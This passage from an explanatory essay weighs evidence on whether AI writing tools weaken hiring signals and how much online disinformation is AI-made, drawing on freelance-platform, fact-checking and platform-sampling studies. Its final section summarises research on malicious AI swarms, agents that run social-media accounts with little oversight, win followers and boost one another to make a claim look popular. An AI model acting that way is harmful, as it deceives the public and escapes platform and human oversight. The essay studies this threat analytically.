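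Wojtowicz and DeDeo acknowledge that the loss of a signal isn't always bad. Spence pointed out that signalling can waste resources. If employers stopped asking for letters that had become worthless, the capable applicant in the example would save her 4. Whether she ended up better off would depend on what employers used instead.

Zeynep Tufekci makes a similar argument about institutions. In a lecture reported by The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, she said that some things in society work because they are difficult, such as job applications, which take time. She compared this difficulty to the friction that holds up a table. In her NeurIPS keynote later that year, she said that generative AI undermines proof of effort, authenticity, accuracy, sincerity and humanity.

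An institution may rely on difficulty as a filter without having chosen to, and its staff may notice only after the difficulty is gone. But difficulty helps only when it keeps out the right people. Some applicants for disability benefits may be too ill to finish a long form, and a chatbot that fills it in for them helps them. Tufekci's argument helps identify where AI might do damage, but finding out whether it has done so requires data from before and after people started using it.

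### Tailored applications on Freelancer.com

Some of the best data come from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and workers around the world bid for them with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) covers about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. The jobs drew 2.7 million applications, some before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and some after.

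Galdin and Silbert measured how closely each proposal fitted the job by having a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, score it from 0 to 2 on each of nine questions. Five questions concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood how complex the task was. The other four concerned general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. The tailoring questions counted double, and a proposal scored zero on them if it was almost identical to another by the same worker. On a small sample, the model disagreed with a human reader no more than two human readers disagreed with each other.

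Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average) improved a worker's chances as much as a price cut of $25.67. In applications from late March 2024 onwards, it helped only as much as a cut of $14.85. Scores had also become more spread out, so the value of each extra point fell even more, by almost two thirds.

Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of only about a minute and a half between opening a job post and applying. But those who took longer wrote more tailored proposals, and when employers hired them, they were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In April 2023 the site introduced its own AI writing tool. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 out of 18 for tailoring, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and the ones that workers spent longer on scored lower. After ChatGPT, a high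 score no longer predicted that a worker would do the job well.

The average number of applications per job also rose, from 29 to 63, which may itself be partly an effect of AI. But the timing still suggests that the writing tools were a cause. Among applications that employers had probably looked at, three extra points raised the chance of being hired by 30 to 40% until ChatGPT came out. The figure then began to fall, and it dropped to about 10% after the site launched its tool.

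Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if proposals revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers had to rely more on price, which put abler workers at a disadvantage because they tended to need higher pay to take a job. Reputation and other visible characteristics helped little because they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

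Nobody has observed that shift in hiring, and the simulation removes more information than the real market lost, since employers there still valued a tailored proposal at $14.85, more than half its former worth. Even in the simulation, employers gained slightly because lower wages made up for weaker hires. Workers' total gains from the market fell by 4%, and the combined gains of both sides fell by 1%. Able workers who lost jobs to less able ones bore most of the harm.

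Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined the launch of the same writing tool more closely. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, so Cui and colleagues compared changes in those workers' results with changes in everyone else's. They used a simpler measure of tailoring, based on the keywords a letter shared with the job post. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.36 standard deviations, and the weakest writers gained most. It also raised the chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by 3.6 percentage points from a base of 7%. The callback estimate is imprecise, and the advantage faded after two months although the letters stayed just as tailored. The researchers suggest that employers may have learned to recognise letters written with the tool.

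Across 5.5 million applications from January to September 2023, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51% after the AI tool launched, and its link to job offers weakened by 79%. Yet workers used the tool for only about 17% of the letters they sent after the launch. They may have written some of the other letters with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month before the launch. Since employers couldn't see who had used AI, they had reason to discount every tailored letter, including those that people had written themselves.

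Both studies found that tailoring lost much of its value, although they measured tailoring differently. But they cover overlapping periods on one crowded website for short jobs, so they are not independent evidence about hiring in general. Their findings on effort also seem to conflict. Cui and colleagues found that workers who spent longer editing the tool's drafts were more likely to get an offer, while Galdin and Silbert found that proposals written with the tool scored lower when workers spent longer on them. Perhaps editing improves a letter in ways that neither measure of tailoring detects.

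Both studies also support the claim that outsiders lose most, since a newcomer with no reviews can't make up for that by writing a better letter. Cui and colleagues found that the link between review scores and callbacks strengthened by 5%, though the link with job offers did not change. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth as much as a price cut of $27.96 before ChatGPT and $46.24 afterwards.

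Employers who fall back on reputation may be acting sensibly. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) models applicants who have the same credentials but differ in how easily they can polish an application. As those differences grow, the hiring rule that does the most good overall comes closer to ignoring the polished material and choosing on credentials and work history alone. Qian and Yu propose admitting people with strong credentials directly, without a cover letter or take-home assignment. Some of the others could still qualify by submitting such material, judged by a standard that depends on their credentials, but this route would fill a smaller share of the places as the differences in polishing grew.

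### When AI sharpens a signal

AI can make applications more or less informative, depending on how much it helps experts and non-experts. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) treat the quality of a pitch as the sum of the writer's effort, her expertise, the boost from AI and luck. The reader wants to know only her expertise. If experts gain far more from AI than non-experts do, the gap between their pitches widens and the reader can tell the two groups apart more easily, but if non-experts gain more, the gap narrows and the groups become harder to distinguish.

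AI makes readers more accurate only if the covariance between expertise and the boost (a measure of how strongly the two rise together) lies outside a range that runs from a negative number to a positive one. A slightly larger boost for experts isn't enough, because the boost also varies between people for reasons unrelated to expertise, and this variation acts like extra luck. With the paper's illustrative values (a variance of 1 for expertise, 1 for luck and 2 for the boost), the covariance has to exceed about 0.62. A very negative covariance would also help in principle, since readers could pick out the experts by their worse pitches, but Cowgill and colleagues think this unlikely in practice.

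Cowgill and colleagues tested the model in 2023 with 343 people who wrote pitches for a job or a start-up. Each person wrote about one field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT's help. Another 801 people with experience in the relevant field estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert, and they knew which pitches ChatGPT had helped with. The researchers report that AI increased screening errors by 4 to 9%, but the evidence for this is mixed. Evaluators became measurably less certain, but their average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be chance.

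ChatGPT helped non-experts more among writers from English-speaking countries, but experts more among writers from other countries, and evaluators judged those experts more accurately when they used it. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that people who know a field also know its English vocabulary, which helps them direct the model. This complicates the claim that outsiders lose most. The student who emails a foreign professor may be writing in her third language, and AI may let the professor see how good she is.

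AI's effect on the gap between strong and weak candidates also depends on the task. In a podcast episode named after the paper *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill told the economists Benzell and Fradkin that AI may help weak candidates most when a test has a low ceiling, because strong candidates who already score close to the maximum have little room to improve. A more open-ended task might let experts pull further ahead. The paper describes an informal demonstration in which a trained artist and a novice both made pictures with the image generator DALL·E, and the novice felt that the tool had widened the gap between them.

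These results come from the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which often produced its best output only for knowledgeable users. Newer models can write a convincing pitch from much vaguer instructions, which probably helps non-experts most on short written tasks.

### Whether an AI-written letter deceives anyone

An applicant who has a model write her letter may state only facts. Cowgill pointed out to Benzell and Fradkin that people can sound much more knowledgeable with AI without misrepresenting their experience. He compared AI to tutoring for college entrance tests, which may have weakened another signal without anyone lying.

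But a person can deceive without saying anything false, as the example of the borrowed police uniform shows. Suppose the applicant knows that the employer will take a detailed letter as proof that she spent an hour studying his company, and she sends one for that reason without having looked at the company. If he believes she studied it, she has deceived him. She could have sent the same letter without deceiving him if she had studied the company and used the model to tidy her sentences.

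An AI-written apology is more likely to deceive, because the person who receives it cares mainly about the thinking behind it. Someone who sends one without reflecting on what he did gives the false impression that he has, even if every sentence is accurate. But someone who has thought hard and can't find the words may use AI to say what he means.

Readers also adapt, and a signal they no longer believe can't deceive them. Cowgill and colleagues' evaluators gave higher marks to pitches written with ChatGPT's help, but did not think the writers were any more likely to be experts. On average, they estimated a 45% chance that a writer was an expert, with or without AI, when about half were. They allowed for the extra polish but still found it harder to tell experts from non-experts. On Freelancer.com, where employers didn't know who had used the tool, its users had an advantage for about two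 months. If that advantage ended because employers caught on, the loss of information outlasted the deception.

Tarsney's definition, by contrast, ignores intention. It counts an AI-written letter as deceptive if it leads an employer to overrate a weak applicant, but not if it gives him a fair view of a strong one. Neither definition covers the applicant who writes her own careful letter and finds that employers no longer give it much weight. She has deceived nobody, but like the mother's real daughter, whose call is cut off, she is doubted because other people's use of AI has made suspicion reasonable. Requiring every applicant to disclose AI use would protect her if employers could verify the disclosures. It would do less for an employer whose applicants all use AI, since Cowgill's evaluators already knew which pitches ChatGPT had helped with.

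## How much deceptive content online is made with AI

Freelancer.com records every application, so researchers know that the number of applications per job more than doubled as AI writing tools spread. Nobody keeps such a record of falsehoods online, so researchers count whatever they can find, and people often quote the results as if they all measured the same thing.

The broadest measure counts all synthetic content, deceptive or not. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) cites a Guardian report from December 2025 that more than 20% of the videos YouTube showed to new users were "AI slop". Much slop is absurd or humorous and fools nobody, so this figure is a poor measure of deception. A narrower measure is AI's share of misinformation. But the environment claim depends on the total amount of misinformation, because only the total shows whether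 AI has added falsehoods or just replaced cheapfakes.

Suppose the users of a platform see 1,000 misleading posts a month, none of them made with AI, and a year later AI accounts for 20%. That share could mean that 200 AI fakes replaced 200 cheapfakes, which leaves the total at 1,000 and users no worse off. It could also mean that all 1,000 cheapfakes are still there and AI has added 250 fakes, for a total of 1,250.

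AI's share of misinformation limits how much AI can have added to the total. If AI makes a share *s* of misinformation, and none of it replaced misinformation that people would have made anyway, the total is 1/(1 − *s*) times what it would otherwise have been. The highest shares in the recent studies are about 24%, which gives 1.32, or an increase of roughly a third. That is a lot, but it is small compared with the fall in costs that Musser calculated. The limit holds only if researchers recognise the AI items, and it covers only posts that somebody noticed, so even a large number of unseen AI posts wouldn't show up in these studies.

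### Full Fact's 112 suspected AI fakes

Full Fact is a British charity that checks claims by politicians, the media and social-media users. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, who work there and at the University of Westminster, searched its website for words such as "AI" and "artificial". They added some articles that the charity's internal records linked to AI. After they removed false matches by hand, 112 fact checks remained, published between January 2025 and March 2026. Confirmed or suspected AI claims made up 24% of everything Full Fact checked in that period. The same method would have given 8% a year earlier.

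In many of these cases, AI use is only suspected. The fact checkers were certain that AI was involved in 33 of the 112 and almost certain in another 13. In the rest they called it likely or possible, or gave no estimate. If the 112 checks are the ones behind the 24%, counting only the 46 firmer cases would lower AI's share to about 10%. The announcement of the study, Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), describes nearly a quarter of the charity's checks as concerning AI-generated false content, without this qualification. Much of the doubt is about audio. Many of the videos have a voice like that of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, and a skilled impersonator could have produced the voice in some of them.

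Full Fact also favours claims that are spreading widely, could do damage or would make a good case study, and it finds some of them in posts that Facebook and Instagram users flag. In about three months at the end of 2025, it checked at least 45 claims from videos announcing invented curfews, fines and taxes, according to its *New wave of fake stories about curbs on personal freedoms* (2025). One video announced a £500 charge for Christmas decorations. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues think the same or related people may have made many of the videos from one template. So a few prolific video makers can considerably raise AI's share of checked claims when Full Fact decides to cover many of their videos.

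The number of checks can't show whether falsehoods have become more common, because it depends on how many people Full Fact employs. If 112 checks are 24% of the total, the charity published about 470 in fifteen months, or one a day, and it would still publish one a day if there were twice as many falsehoods. Better detection can also raise AI's share of the checks without any change in what people post. Thirteen of the 112 items had a Google watermark that only Google's SynthID detector could find, and a checker without that tool might have taken some of them for fakes made without AI.

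The 112 items drew tens of millions of views in total, and 22 had at least a million each. An image of fictional characters at a protest in Turkey had more than 11 million views on X. A fake video of the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK had only about 2,000, yet it came up at Prime Minister's Questions. These two fakes have equal weight in a count of items, but weighting them by views would give the Freeman video almost none.

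### How many could do harm

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues define harm as a verifiable injury to the interests of a person, a group or society. A false belief isn't enough, and neither is a moment of fear or anger. To count as potentially harmful, an item has to pass three tests:

- It gives people a substantially false understanding, and isn't just wrong in a detail.
- Enough people believe it to bring about the harm in question, which may take tens of thousands for a boycott but only one for a shooting.
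- Those who believe it have the means and the motive to act on it, either now or after hearing similar claims repeatedly.

Earlier research must also show that similar claims have had similar effects. By this standard, 46 of the 112 items had a substantive potential for harm (by coincidence, the same number as the firmer AI cases). One was an image of a "migrant mob" with axes in a Birmingham hospital, an event that never happened. Elon Musk shared it, and it had more than 1.7 million views. Similar false stories about dangerous outsiders have contributed to mob violence in India.

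The other 66 had little or no such potential. In 17 cases the error was too narrow to matter. For example, a picture of Nicolás Maduro being led off a plane was fake, but the United States really had captured him. Another 19 were about something inconsequential, such as Rishi Sunak in a hospital bed. In 24 cases too few people believed the claim, and in the remaining six the people who believed it couldn't or wouldn't act on it. Popularity was a poor guide to this potential, since more than half of the items with at least a million views were among the 66.

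The test measures potential harm, and nobody checked whether these 46 items hurt anyone. It also requires difficult predictions, and doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison warned that this could lead its users to rate items inconsistently. The team reviewed its ratings centrally to reduce that problem. By these ratings, about one in ten of all Full Fact's checks concerned a suspected AI item that could plausibly hurt somebody.

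### What people see on six platforms

Fact checkers look for falsehoods, so their records don't show how common falsehoods are among the posts people see. The European project SIMODS was designed to measure this. Its second report, Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, came out in March 2026 and covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain.

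The researchers searched for about 100 keywords in each language, on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half of the keywords were neutral, such as "migrants", and the others were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam". The searches returned about 3.3 million posts from October 2025, and the researchers used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. They then drew 500 posts for each platform in each country, weighted by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000. A professional fact checker labelled every post, and a second independently labelled a fifth of them.

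Prevalence here means *M*/(*M* + *C* + *U*), where *M* is the number of posts with a false or misleading claim that may cause public harm, *C* the number of credible posts and *U* the number of unverifiable posts, such as opinions. The fact checkers also judged whether each misleading post contained AI-generated images or video. They did not try to identify AI-written text, which is much harder to recognise by eye. The last column of the table below is the product of the other two figures.

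| Platform | Prevalence of misinformation, with 95% interval | AI-made share of that misinformation | AI-made misinformation as a share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% (22.6 to 27.5) | 24% | 6.0% |
| Facebook | 14.9% (13.2 to 16.8) | 7% | 1.0% |
| YouTube | 12.3% (10.6 to 13.9) | 19% | 2.3% |
| X | 10.6% (9.0 to 12.2) | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 7.7% (6.5 to 9.2) | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% (0.5 to 1.5) | None found | None found |

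These percentages describe TikTok posts on five contentious subjects, including vaccines and Ukraine, not TikTok as a whole. The researchers chose some of the search terms because misleading posts use them. The intervals account for the size of the sample and for disagreement between fact checkers, but not for the choice of keywords.

Prevalence rose from about 20% to 25% on TikTok and from about 8.5% to 12% on YouTube between the first wave, in spring 2025, and the second. It stayed roughly level on Facebook, X and Instagram. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* presents the agreement between the two waves as proof that the project measures lasting features of the platforms. The results fit that claim for most of the platforms, but YouTube's figure grew by about 40% in about six months.

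The platforms where misinformation became more prevalent, TikTok and YouTube, also have the most AI-made misinformation. On TikTok, misinformation without AI images or video made up 19% of posts in the second wave, about the same as all misinformation in the first, as we would expect if AI fakes had added to existing misinformation. On YouTube, misinformation without AI made up 10% of posts in the second wave, more than the 8.5% for all misinformation in the first, so AI can explain at most about 2.3 points of the 3.8-point rise.

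This is the best evidence in these studies that AI has added to the total, but it is limited. Nobody measured the AI share in spring 2025, and if it was already substantial, AI explains less of the increase. Prevalence can also differ between waves because the news did. And because prevalence is a share, it rises when credible posts lose viewers, even if as many people see falsehoods as before. The posts in the first wave had about 24 billion views and those in the second about 18 billion, though the drop may partly reflect how the team collected the posts.

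Science Feedback uses the term "mis/disinformation" because a fact checker can't tell from a single post whether its author meant to mislead. The figures therefore include honest mistakes as well as deliberate deception. A YouTube video in which "Dr. Isabela Navarro" says that honey raises testosterone seems deliberately deceptive. She is an AI-generated avatar with a white coat and fake diplomas, and her channel makes money from advertising. Anyone could make the claim about honey without AI, but here AI was used to create a fake doctor who makes it.

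The video had no AI label. Only 16.5% of the AI-made misinformation in the sample had one, and Science Feedback gives rates of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook, 0.9% for YouTube and zero elsewhere. These are probably each platform's labelled posts as a share of all the AI-made posts, since they add up to about 16.5%. If they were rates within each platform, the overall rate couldn't be higher than 14%.

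### Signs of replacement and signs of addition

Older evidence suggested that AI was mostly replacing other methods of deception. A Google-led study from 2024 covered 135,838 fact checks of images and other media, according to an article republished by the Lifeboat Foundation. AI-made media rose sharply from 2023 while other kinds of manipulation became less common, and the proportion of claims that relied on images did not rise. But the number of fact checkers limits these data too, so checks of AI images may have crowded out checks of other fakes that were still circulating.

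In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) studied about 152,000 Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers on X write and rate, together with the posts they correct. The data runs to January 2026. They labeled the posts by searching the notes for telling phrases and having a language model, Gemma 3, look at each post and its note. In a check of 600 posts, people agreed with the labels 87 to 95% of the time, depending on the category.

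| Type of misleading media | Share of noted images | Share of noted videos |
|---|---|---|
| Real but miscaptioned | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% |

Cheapfakes with a false caption were the most common type throughout. Full Fact has also warned that misleading use of genuine information is more common than fabrication, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026). This is unsurprising, since writing a false caption already takes almost no effort and AI can't make it much easier.

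The monthly number of Community Notes about AI-made media rose, with jumps after the release of new image and video generators, while the number about edited media stayed fairly steady. AI-made media therefore seems to have mostly added to edited media, since notes about edited pictures should have declined if AI had mainly replaced Photoshop. But the number of notes also depends on how many people write them, and Community Notes has expanded around the world since it began in 2021. With more volunteers looking, the number of notes about edited pictures could have stayed steady even if there were fewer such pictures.

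AI's share on X is 13 to 16% in this dataset but 4.4% in the SIMODS sample. The two figures don't conflict. Chrysidis and colleagues counted only images and videos that volunteers had corrected, whereas Science Feedback divided by all misleading posts, including plain text, and weighted them by views. (How far AI-made posts travel once somebody has published them is a separate matter.)

### Machine-written text

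Text is the cheapest content to generate and the hardest to recognise as machine-written. In *Beyond Speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) ran two detectors on social-media posts that professional fact checkers had matched to claims they had checked. They counted a post as machine-written if one detector gave it the highest possible score for machine authorship and the other scored it above the minimum. The share of such posts rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023 and 2.15% in 2024. These figures are now out of date, especially as the 2024 data stop in March.

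Macko and colleagues argue that at least 93% of the posts they flagged were machine-written, because that was their method's worst result on test collections. But machines wrote at least half of the texts in those collections. When machines write only about one text in fifty, false alarms make up a far larger share of what a detector flags.

On the test collection of social-media posts, the method caught 50% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 1.1% of human ones. If 219 of 10,000 posts were machine-written, it would flag about 109 of those and about 106 of the human posts, for a total of 215, or the published 2.15%. So the true share may well have been about 2%, but only because the missed texts and the false alarms happen to cancel out, and roughly half of the flagged posts would have been written by humans. The 0.93% for 2021, before ChatGPT existed, is about what the method would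 find if there were no machine-written posts. A different calculation by Macko and colleagues, based on the detectors' average scores, put the share in 2023 between 1.5% and 15%.

They also tested English-language news articles about American elections from April to October 2023. The detectors flagged 3.27% of the fake articles and 2.61% of the real ones. If that small gap is real, writers of false news were using AI only slightly more than writers of real news, and a count of AI-written articles would have been a bad measure of deception. In a sample of 2024 election posts on X, both true and false, the share flagged rose more than fivefold to 2.39% in November.

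### Outlets that post by the thousand

Once investigators have identified an outlet, such as DC Weekly, they can count everything it publishes without judging each item separately. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, followed a network of TikTok accounts posing as British news brands, with names such as Albion News. Its videos typically combine real footage of politicians or newsreaders with AI-generated audio. The network grew from 29 accounts in June 2025 to 73 in October, and had posted 6,042 videos by early December. That is about thirteen times as many items as Full Fact seems to have checked, on all subjects, in fifteen months.

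Most of the videos had small audiences. In the first eight days of December, the accounts posted 197 videos and drew 943,000 views in total, or just under 4,800 per video. A single successful fake, such as the image of the Turkish protest, got more than ten times that total.

Digital Watch's *AI tools enable large-scale monetisation of political misinformation in the UK* (2025) reports a larger count by the non-profit group Reset Tech, which found more than 150 YouTube channels hostile to the Labour Party. In 2025, these channels published over 56,000 videos and drew nearly 1.2 billion views, or about one video per channel per day and 21,000 views per video. Many of the videos had AI-generated scripts, but Reset Tech chose the channels by their message, so the total doesn't show how many videos were made with AI or how many were false.

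AI clearly saved effort in both cases, since few people could write, narrate and edit a new video every day for an audience of a few thousand. But neither count measures what the viewers would have watched otherwise. Someone who already followed angry political channels may have swapped one for another.

### What would show that the total has risen

The most useful data would be random samples of all public posts, drawn by the platforms in proportion to views, so that nobody's choice of keywords affects the result. Science Feedback asked all six companies for 200,000 posts per language under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Only LinkedIn, where misinformation is rarest, supplied them. TikTok and YouTube let the team search their data but not draw a random sample, and X refused the request.

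Researchers would also need a baseline from before ChatGPT's release. SIMODS began in 2025, when AI fakes were already common. Fact checkers could label old posts now, using the same rules as for new ones. But the platforms would have to include posts they have since deleted, because deleted posts are more likely to have been false.

The samples would have to come with total views, because misinformation's share of views can rise even as people see less of it. If misinformation goes from 20% of 24 billion views to 25% of 18 billion, its views fall from 4.8 billion to 4.5 billion.

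Finally, researchers would have to separate AI-made falsehoods from the rest, using watermarks where they exist and, for text, detectors whose error rates were measured on similar posts. If views of AI-made falsehoods rose, AI would probably have added to the total if views of other falsehoods held steady, and replaced other falsehoods if their views fell by the same amount. A war or an election could increase views of both kinds at once, so the weeks just before and after the release of a powerful new generator would be especially informative.

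Any such sample would cover only public posts, so it would miss forged invoices, messages in encrypted chats, and calls like the one Deborah Del Mastro answered in Martinez.

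## Whether making or spreading falsehoods is the harder part

The TikTok accounts that posed as British news brands published about 25 AI-assisted videos a day in early December 2025, yet the average video drew fewer than 4,800 views. This is consistent with what Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* They wrote that generative AI gives people who spread disinformation "a cost reduction, not new capabilities", because the hard part has always been getting it to an audience. If they are right, the cost claim can be true while the environment claim is mostly false, at least for falsehoods aimed at the public.

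### Why cheaper fakes may change little

Suppose a hoaxer pays $100 to make a fake and $900 to get it into a million people's feeds. If AI makes the fake free to produce, the same $1,000 reaches only about 1.1 million people, because the cost of spreading it is the main limit on its reach.

In their longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that spreading disinformation costs far more than creating it, and that AI does not lower the cost of spreading it. They give no figures for either cost. Their main example is a 2023 hoax in which somebody tweeted an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon. The picture was poor, with fence bars that blurred together, and the local fire department and others soon debunked it. It still caused a short panic and moved the stock market.

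Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI contributed very little to the hoax. An old photograph of a bombing could have been enough, and a hoaxer who wanted to crash the market could have got a better fake by paying a digital artist for ten minutes' work. The hoax spread because the account had Twitter's blue check, which made it look like a news organisation, and because several verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers retweeted it.

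Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right about the picture, but the hoaxer seems to have reached his audience easily too. Blue checks had become cheap and easy to get, which they blame on Twitter, and other people retweeted him for free. So a platform can ease the limit on spreading falsehoods by changing one of its own rules, and the number of fakes people can make then matters more.

Another passage in the same essay also seems to count against the objection. On TikTok and similar platforms, an algorithm chooses what people watch, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that it responds to what a video contains rather than who made it. Some synthetic videos have had tens of millions of views this way. This kind of reach depends more on luck than on payment, and cheap production lets people try more often. If one video in 10,000 becomes a hit, somebody who can afford to make 100 videos has a 1%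 chance of at least one hit, while 10,000 videos would give them a 63% chance.

Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception for fraud with cloned voices, which they accept is a new capability. This kind of fraud doesn't need a mass audience, because the callers only have to reach one person, as they did with Deborah Del Mastro.

### Whether people want more falsehoods

Even free distribution might change little if few people want more misinformation than they already get. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that a larger supply raises consumption only if misinformation is scarce or people can't find the kind they want. They see no sign of either. Misinformation is abundant and, unlike good journalism, rarely behind a paywall. People also care less about the details of a false story than about the narrative it supports, so an existing story is usually enough.

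Simon, Altay and Mercier draw their evidence mainly from studies of what people read and watch, most of them older than ChatGPT. The average internet user in these studies consumes very little misinformation, while a small and very active group consumes most of it. People in that group have the same access as everybody else, but they tend to trust institutions less or to be stronger partisans. Similarly, conspiracy theories are easy to find online in almost every country, but they are more popular in countries with more corruption. People's attention is also limited, so a new falsehood has to compete with old ones. Because reliable content is so much more common, the three researchers estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content for the net effect to favor misinformation.

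This argument is convincing for stories that people enjoy because they already agree with them, but less so for forgeries that people read because they think they are true. The traders who reacted to the fake Pentagon picture wanted news quickly, and the picture looked like news. A forger can exploit the large demand for accurate information without anybody wanting to be misled.

Simon, Altay and Mercier also admit that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media. They mention in a footnote that chatbots might one day pose as real people, form relationships with many users at once and then give them misinformation, but in 2023 they set this aside as entirely speculative.

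### What happened in the 2024 elections

Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a flood of election misinformation, and they tested that prediction against the 2024 elections. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. They judged whether each was meant to deceive and estimated what the deceptive ones would have cost without AI.

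Half of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI avatars to present the news so that the government could not retaliate against them, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. The other 39 aimed to deceive, including four financial scams that used politicians' faces. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that a Photoshop expert, video editor or voice actor could have made something similar to each of the deceptive political fakes for a few hundred dollars at most.

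Other forgers did not use AI. One group hired actors for a video that accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run. In India, somebody cut the word "not" out of a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a News Literacy Project count of misinformation about the American election, in which cheapfakes (fakes made without AI) appeared seven times as often as AI content. In Bangladesh, the ratio was more than 20 to 1.

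A few hundred dollars is not much for a single fake, but at $300 each, the 6,042 videos from the fake British news brands would have cost $1.8 million. Kapoor and Narayanan priced each item separately, so their estimates don't show any savings from producing fakes in bulk. Their database also contains only what journalists noticed, and an AI imitation of a president is much easier to notice than an account that posts machine-written text. They concede that entries may be missing, though they point out that a similar list by the German Marshall Fund had only 133 entries.

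The best-known fake of 2024 was a robocall in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact, a street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. A human impersonator would have charged more, but the recording would have been sent to the same phones. The political consultant who hired the magician faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the scheme.

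AI did not reduce those penalties, and people with careers to protect seem to take them seriously. *Generative Propaganda* (September 2025), which is not the DC Weekly study of the same name, found that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because this lowered their legal and reputational risks. A foreign operator using a false name has much less to fear from a prosecutor. The paper also found that social context limits whether content resonates or reaches people, and criticised Kapoor, Narayanan and Simon for concentrating on quality, cost and distribution.

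Two of the biggest falsehoods of the American campaign were that migrants were eating pets and that the government was mishandling hurricane relief. The security researcher Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the spread of either. In the same article, the political scientist Daniel Schiff said that deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility and cementing misleading impressions of candidates. That fits the demand argument, since people who already dislike a candidate are the most likely to share a deepfake of that candidate.

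Simon and Altay, in their July 2025 review, agree that other influences mattered more than AI in 2024, above all politicians' willingness to lie. They base much of their case on older research into campaigning. Spending on the 2024 American election cycle exceeded $15 billion, including $1.35 billion for online advertisements on Google and Meta. Yet an analysis of 40 earlier field experiments estimated that the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choices in general elections was zero. If well-funded professional campaigns change hardly any votes, anonymous accounts posting free content probably won't change many either.

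But these experiments tested open campaigning, usually for candidates voters already knew something about. A person who sees an advertisement knows that somebody is trying to win her vote, but she may not know it when a friendly account in her local gardening group brings up the election. Simon and Altay's conclusion is also about who won, which leaves open whether the fakes did other damage.

All this evidence predates the video generators and agents of 2025 and 2026, so the US midterms of November 2026 are a harder test of the sceptics' view than 2024 was. To settle the question, researchers would have to look for networks of text accounts and record how many voters each fake reached, as well as list the deepfakes that reporters happened to spot.

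### How AI could make spreading cheaper

The main reply to both objections is now the possibility that Simon, Altay and Mercier raised in a footnote. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes groups of AI agents that run social-media accounts with little human oversight. The agents remember past conversations, pursue a common goal in different words, adjust to how people respond, and can work on several platforms at once.

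A swarm would gain an audience in stages. The agents map who talks to whom and pick out communities that might be receptive. They join in, using the community's slang, and gradually win followers. Then they introduce a claim, each in its own words, and like one another's posts so that the platform's algorithm treats the claim as popular. To readers, it looks as though many independent people agree. Meanwhile the agents test different versions and drop the ones that get little response. Older bots also boosted one another, but platforms could find them by looking for accounts that behaved alike.

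If this works, making falsehoods and spreading them become partly the same task. People on social media earn followers by posting and replying, so making posts and replies cheaper also makes it cheaper to build an audience. A thousand accounts that each replied ten times a day would write 3.65 million replies in a year. Those replies would cost about $1.6 million at Musser's average of $0.44 for a human post, and about $91,000 at 2.5 cents, the lower of the earlier estimates for a diligent agent.

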